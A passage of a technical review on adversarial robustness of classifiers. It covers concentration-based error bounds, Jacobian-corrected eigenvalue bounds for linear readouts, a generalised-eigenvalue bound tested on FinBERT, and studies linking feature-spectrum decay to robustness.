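The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a lower limit on adversarial error for any classifier. One explanation of adversarial examples is that a similar limit applies to real images because they are so concentrated that most of them lie within a small perturbation of any set of errors of moderate size. Prescott and colleagues tested this explanation on image benchmarks. They searched for half-spaces that contain a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε.

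Their search starts from the principal components of the data. It raises each component's entries to various powers, to balance a large variance along the weight vector against a small sum of absolute weights, and keeps the half-space that grows least. On simulated Gaussian data with spherical covariance, the search found a region that grew from 50% to 84.18%, compared with a true optimum of 84.13%. The table compares the results on image test data with those of an earlier method by Mahloujifar and colleagues.

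| Dataset | Share of errors required | Limit per pixel | Earlier estimate after expansion | Half-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of images could thus be at least 93.7% accurate under attack, whereas the earlier method had found only about 82%. The half-space contains 5.2% of the test images before the attack, so if the images were Gaussian along its normal, the attack would amount to a shift of only 0.09 standard deviations. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these benchmarks.

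The conclusion is sound, since a single slowly growing region is enough to refute a claim about all regions. But it does not show that anyone can train the corresponding classifier, which makes errors inside the half-space and agrees with the true labels everywhere else. Prescott and colleagues note that this classifier may not be learnable. The search also ignores the labels, which can make the limit far too optimistic, as Zhang and Evans showed for Gaussian classes.

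The estimates also use a different norm from the eigenvalue bounds. A limit of 8/255 on each of the 3,072 pixel values allows some perturbations with an L2 length as large as 1.74, but it includes all perturbations only up to an L2 length of 0.031. The CIFAR-10 figure therefore applies directly to L2 attacks only for budgets up to 0.031. A similar search could also handle larger L2 budgets, and it would be simpler because it could look for large variance without considering the sum of absolute weights.

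## Measurements on linear readouts of learned features

Many current systems apply a linear classifier to features computed by a neural network. The network turns an input x into a feature vector h(x), and a weight vector θ, called a linear readout, gives the score θᵀh(x). The last layer of most deep classifiers is a linear readout.

The theory of linear classifiers applies to a readout with h(x) in place of x and Σ as the within-class covariance of the features. The eigenvalues of Σ then bound the Rayleigh quotient as before. But the budget ε now limits the size of a change to h(x), whereas an attacker can usually change only x. A small change to x may change h(x) a lot or hardly at all.

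### From input perturbations to feature perturbations

For a small perturbation δ of the input, the features change by approximately Jδ. Here J is the network's Jacobian at x, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of feature i with respect to input coordinate j. The score changes by θᵀJδ, which is the inner product of Jᵀθ and δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε‖Jᵀθ‖ in absolute value, so to first order the standardised shift is

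s = ε‖Jᵀθ‖ / √(θᵀΣθ)

The formula is the same as before, with ‖Jᵀθ‖ in place of ‖θ‖. If J is the same at every input and the features are Gaussian within each class, the adversarial error is again Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(P_e)). In a real network, J varies from input to input, so no single shift s applies to all of them. The adversarial error is then, to first order, the fraction of inputs with yθᵀh(x) ≤ ε‖J(x)ᵀθ‖. This fraction is easy to compute because Jᵀθ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input.

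The whitened version of the worked example shows how much the Jacobian can matter. The inputs have class covariance diag(1, 0.01), and a network that computes the features h(x) = (x₁, 10x₂) whitens them, so both feature eigenvalues equal 1. The eigenvalue bounds therefore coincide, and with a budget of 0.18 they give a shift of 0.18 for every readout.

However, the Jacobian is diag(1, 10). A readout that uses only x₁ does shift by 0.18 under input perturbations, but one that uses only 10x₂ shifts by 1.8. For the most accurate readout, θ = (1, 2), Jᵀθ is (1, 20), which is Fisher's discriminant for the original inputs. Its adversarial error would be 2.0% if calculated from the feature eigenvalues, but the true value is still 26.6%.

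More generally, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix M and the readout by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves every score unchanged, along with ‖Jᵀθ‖ and θᵀΣθ. But if Σ is invertible, a suitable M can give the feature covariance any positive eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues alone therefore cannot determine robustness to input perturbations.

A valid bound has to combine Σ with J. The squared shift divided by ε² is

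θᵀJJᵀθ / θᵀΣθ

which is called a generalised Rayleigh quotient because a second matrix takes the place of the identity in the ordinary one. It lies between the smallest and largest numbers λ for which JJᵀv = λΣv has a nonzero solution v. These numbers are the generalised eigenvalues of the pair (JJᵀ, Σ), and multiplying the features by M does not change them. In the example they are 1 and 100, which gives shifts of 0.18 and 1.8, the same as the bounds from the input covariance.

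### A worst-direction bound for text

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use generalised eigenvalues for text, where the Euclidean length of a change to the input has no obvious meaning. They measure the size of a change by how far it moves the output of a second network, which represents the meaning of a sentence as a vector. Their bound applies to one input at a time and doesn't involve the covariance of the features.

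Let the vector u describe a small change to a sentence. Let J be the Jacobian of the classifier's features with respect to u, and K the Jacobian of the second network's output. To first order, the change moves the features by a squared length of uᵀAu, with A = JᵀJ, and the second network's output by a squared length of uᵀBu, with B = KᵀK. The budget η requires uᵀBu ≤ η². The features can then move by at most η√λ*, where

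λ* = max uᵀAu / uᵀBu

is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B). Substituting z = B^(1/2)u turns the quotient into an ordinary Rayleigh quotient, so λ* is also the largest eigenvalue of B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2). The matrix B must be invertible. Otherwise some changes might move the features without using any of the budget, and the quotient would have no maximum.

For a readout θ of length 1, the largest possible change in the score is η√g, with

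g = θᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀθ

If B is the identity, √g is ‖Jᵀθ‖. To first order, the attacker can flip the prediction exactly when η√g exceeds the distance from h(x) to the boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that g ≤ λ* for every readout, because no change can move the features farther along θ than it moves them in total. Equality holds if θ points in the direction the features can move farthest. A sentence is therefore safe, to first order, whenever η√λ* is at most the distance from h(x) to the boundary.

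The inequality g ≤ λ* was tested on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial text by applying a linear readout to 768 features. The test used the 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly out of 200 on whose sentiment all annotators had agreed. In one setting, u mixed the words of a sentence with other words along 32 random directions. In the other, which covered 185 sentences, u combined the shifts that real paraphrases cause, with a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence. The inequality held for every sentence in both settings. This result mainly checks the code, since the inequality is true of any such matrices.

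The median of log₁₀(λ*/g) was about 2.05 with mixed words and 1.47 with paraphrases, so λ* was typically about 112 times as large as g with mixed words and 30 times as large with paraphrases. Because both quantities are squared lengths, the bound on the change in the score was too large by the square roots of these ratios, about 11 and 5. For the median sentence, the bound therefore guaranteed safety only up to about 1/11 or 1/5 of the budget at which a flip becomes possible to first order.

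A gap of this size is unsurprising with so many features. With 32 directions of change, the matrix JB⁻¹Jᵀ has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues, none larger than λ*. The average g for a random readout in 768 dimensions is the sum of these eigenvalues divided by 768, which is at most λ*/24. Most readouts will be far from the worst direction unless training aligns them with it.

Bounds on the share of sentences that an attacker can flip did no better. The bound that uses a high quantile of λ* reached 100% at a budget barely above zero. The version that uses g reached 100% at a budget of about 0.2, although every generated paraphrase required a budget of at least about 0.25.

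Even the exact first-order condition overestimates how often real paraphrases flip the classification. At large budgets in the paraphrase setting, it classed about 97% of sentences as vulnerable, but the generated paraphrases flipped only about 39%. The gap arises partly because a finite list of paraphrases misses most of the possible changes, and partly from the linear approximation. In a separate test with mixed words, the actual change in the score fell below the first-order prediction once the budget exceeded about 0.03. The Jacobian formula is therefore reliable for small perturbations, but robustness at large budgets still has to be tested with an attack.

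Measurements on images also show that how far the features move is not the same as how far the score moves. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them adversarially. They reduced the features of the last hidden layer to three dimensions and measured how far an attack moved them, relative to the typical distance between images. Under the strongest per-pixel attack, an undefended network lost 85.6 points of accuracy and its features moved by 0.414. One defended network lost 72.1 points and its features moved by 0.300. That defence prevented 28% of the movement but only 16% of the loss in accuracy.

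Ismalej and colleagues also report that the two measures can rank the defences in opposite orders. This comparison is less convincing, because the accuracy ranking uses each network's accuracy against the attack it was trained on, and the attacks differ in strength. At the same nominal budget, one attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points and another by 5.5. All the attacks took a single step, so stronger attacks might change the results.

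### How fast the feature eigenvalues decay

Other researchers have looked for a link between robustness and how fast the feature eigenvalues λ_n fall with their rank n, often by fitting a power law, λ_n ∝ n^(−α). In the linear models of Vilucchio and colleagues, the effect of a steeper spectrum depends on the total variance and on where the weights lie.

The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the nth eigenvalue of the covariance of their responses to natural images decayed as a power of n, with an exponent close to 1. They also proved that, for very large populations of neurons, if the images vary along d dimensions and the responses depend smoothly on the image, the eigenvalues must fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)), which is close to 1/n when d is large. They conjectured that a 1/n spectrum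 balances detail against robustness.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested the conjecture in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* by adding a training penalty that pushes the eigenvalues of a layer's features towards a 1/n curve from the tenth eigenvalue onwards. On handwritten digits, the penalty made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units clearly more robust to single-step and PGD attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The network was not trained on any adversarial examples.

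The results for deeper networks were mixed. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, applying the penalty to the last hidden layer alone had no effect on robustness, although the readout acts on those features. Applying it to all three layers improved robustness. In a convolutional network, penalizing the last layer alone was enough to improve robustness. Nassar and colleagues also whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network, which flattens its spectrum. This reduced robustness, and a 1/n penalty on the last layer did not restore it.

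These experiments change the spectrum deliberately, so they are stronger evidence than comparisons of networks whose spectra happen to differ. But the penalty changes all the trained weights, including those that determine J and θ, so the gain need not come from the spectrum itself. The whitening result has the same limitation, because the next layer's weights could undo the whitening almost exactly. The flat spectrum therefore need not make the network fragile, and training must have produced more fragile weights.

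Results from a more direct method support this reading. Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For a two-class readout, that gradient is a multiple of Jᵀθ, so the penalty acts on the numerator of the corrected shift. These networks were more robust to attacks than those trained with the spectral penalty, but they did not have 1/n spectra, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness.

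Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, provide only correlational evidence about the spectrum. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, one layer at a time, on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Each layer's loss combines the classification loss of a temporary random readout with a term that keeps the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network end to end.

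The layer-by-layer networks reached similar accuracy to the network trained end to end and were much more robust to single-step attacks and Gaussian noise. The feature eigenvalues of every layer followed a broken power law, with one exponent for the leading eigenvalues and another for the rest. The later eigenvalues fell more slowly in the end-to-end network, and Ren and colleagues suggest this explains its weak robustness. In the layer-by-layer networks, deeper layers were more robust and had their variance concentrated in fewer directions, and Ren and colleagues connect these two findings as well.

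The training method could also explain the difference, even if the exponents had no effect. It directly controls the distances between and within classes, which affect how many inputs lie close to a boundary. A steeper spectrum does not always accompany more robustness. In the one-layer network of Nassar and colleagues, the penalty that improved robustness spread the variance over more dimensions than ordinary training did.

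Comparing exponents between papers is risky because they depend on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measures the spectra of CIFAR-10 networks layer by layer and fits only ranks 11 to 200. It leaves out the first ten because, in trained networks, the leading eigenvalues reflect the means of the ten classes. The same difference between pooled and class covariance may affect the exponents that Ren and colleagues fitted to the leading eigenvalues. The paper treats comparisons as meaningful only within its fixed range of ranks.

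Work on robustness also studies spectra other than that of the feature covariance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the covariance of the inputs that a model confidently assigns to a class. For non-robust models, these inputs vary about equally in all directions. Models with higher robust accuracy have a broader spectrum, though this is again a correlation.

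In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) use the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which data points lie within a chosen distance of each other. Their feature assigns each data point its entry in the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, so neighbouring points tend to get similar values. They prove that this feature is robust if the second eigenvalue is well separated from the third and barely changes when the chosen distance changes by twice the attack budget.
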